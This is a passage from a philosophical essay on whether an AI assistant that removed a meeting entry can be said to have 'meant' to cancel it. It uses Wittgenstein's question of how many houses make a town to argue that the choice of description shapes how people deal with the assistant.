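These replies work where the criteria are settled, but less well for the assistant, which meets some criteria and fails others. Staff in two offices might know all the same facts about it, including everything engineers can find out about its workings, yet those in one might say that it meant to cancel the meeting and those in the other that the software deleted an entry. Someone who thinks an intention is an inner cause will insist that at most one description is right. A follower of Wittgenstein can reply with the question from §18 of how many houses it takes before a town begins to be a town. She can still think the choice of description matters, because each goes with a different way of dealing with the assistant, with the first office asking it for an explanation and the second calling the developer.
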